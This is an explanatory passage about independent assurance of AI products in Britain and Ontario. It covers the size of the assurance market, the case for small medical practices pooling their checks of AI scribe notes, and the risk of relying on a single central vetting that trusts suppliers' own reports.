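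Clients can hire an outside tester. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent testers were a relatively small part of it. The department expects the market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year, if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. The government published this forecast as part of a plan for economic growth and wanted Britain to lead the world in selling assurance. A larger market would give buyers more choice of tester, but its size would not show whether the tests are any good, especially where the supplier chooses and pays the tester.

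Small clients may do better by sharing the work. A practice that checks ten notes and finds no serious errors can't rule out an error rate of one in four. If 1,000 practices each did this with the same version of the system and the same definition of an error, finding no serious errors in the 10,000 notes would suggest a rate below about one in 2,300, even allowing for some similarity between notes from the same practice. The practices could also negotiate one contract together. NHS England already tells organisations without the tools to write a safety case to ask their local health board for help.

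Sharing a check also carries a risk, because every client then depends on it. A central agency vetted AI scribes for Ontario's doctors, and most would have had no reason to repeat its work. Two of those doctors complain in *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate, 2026) that the agency relied too much on what suppliers reported about themselves. A doctor who used the approved list could have found some of a product's faults in about ten minutes by reading a mock consultation aloud to it and checking the note.
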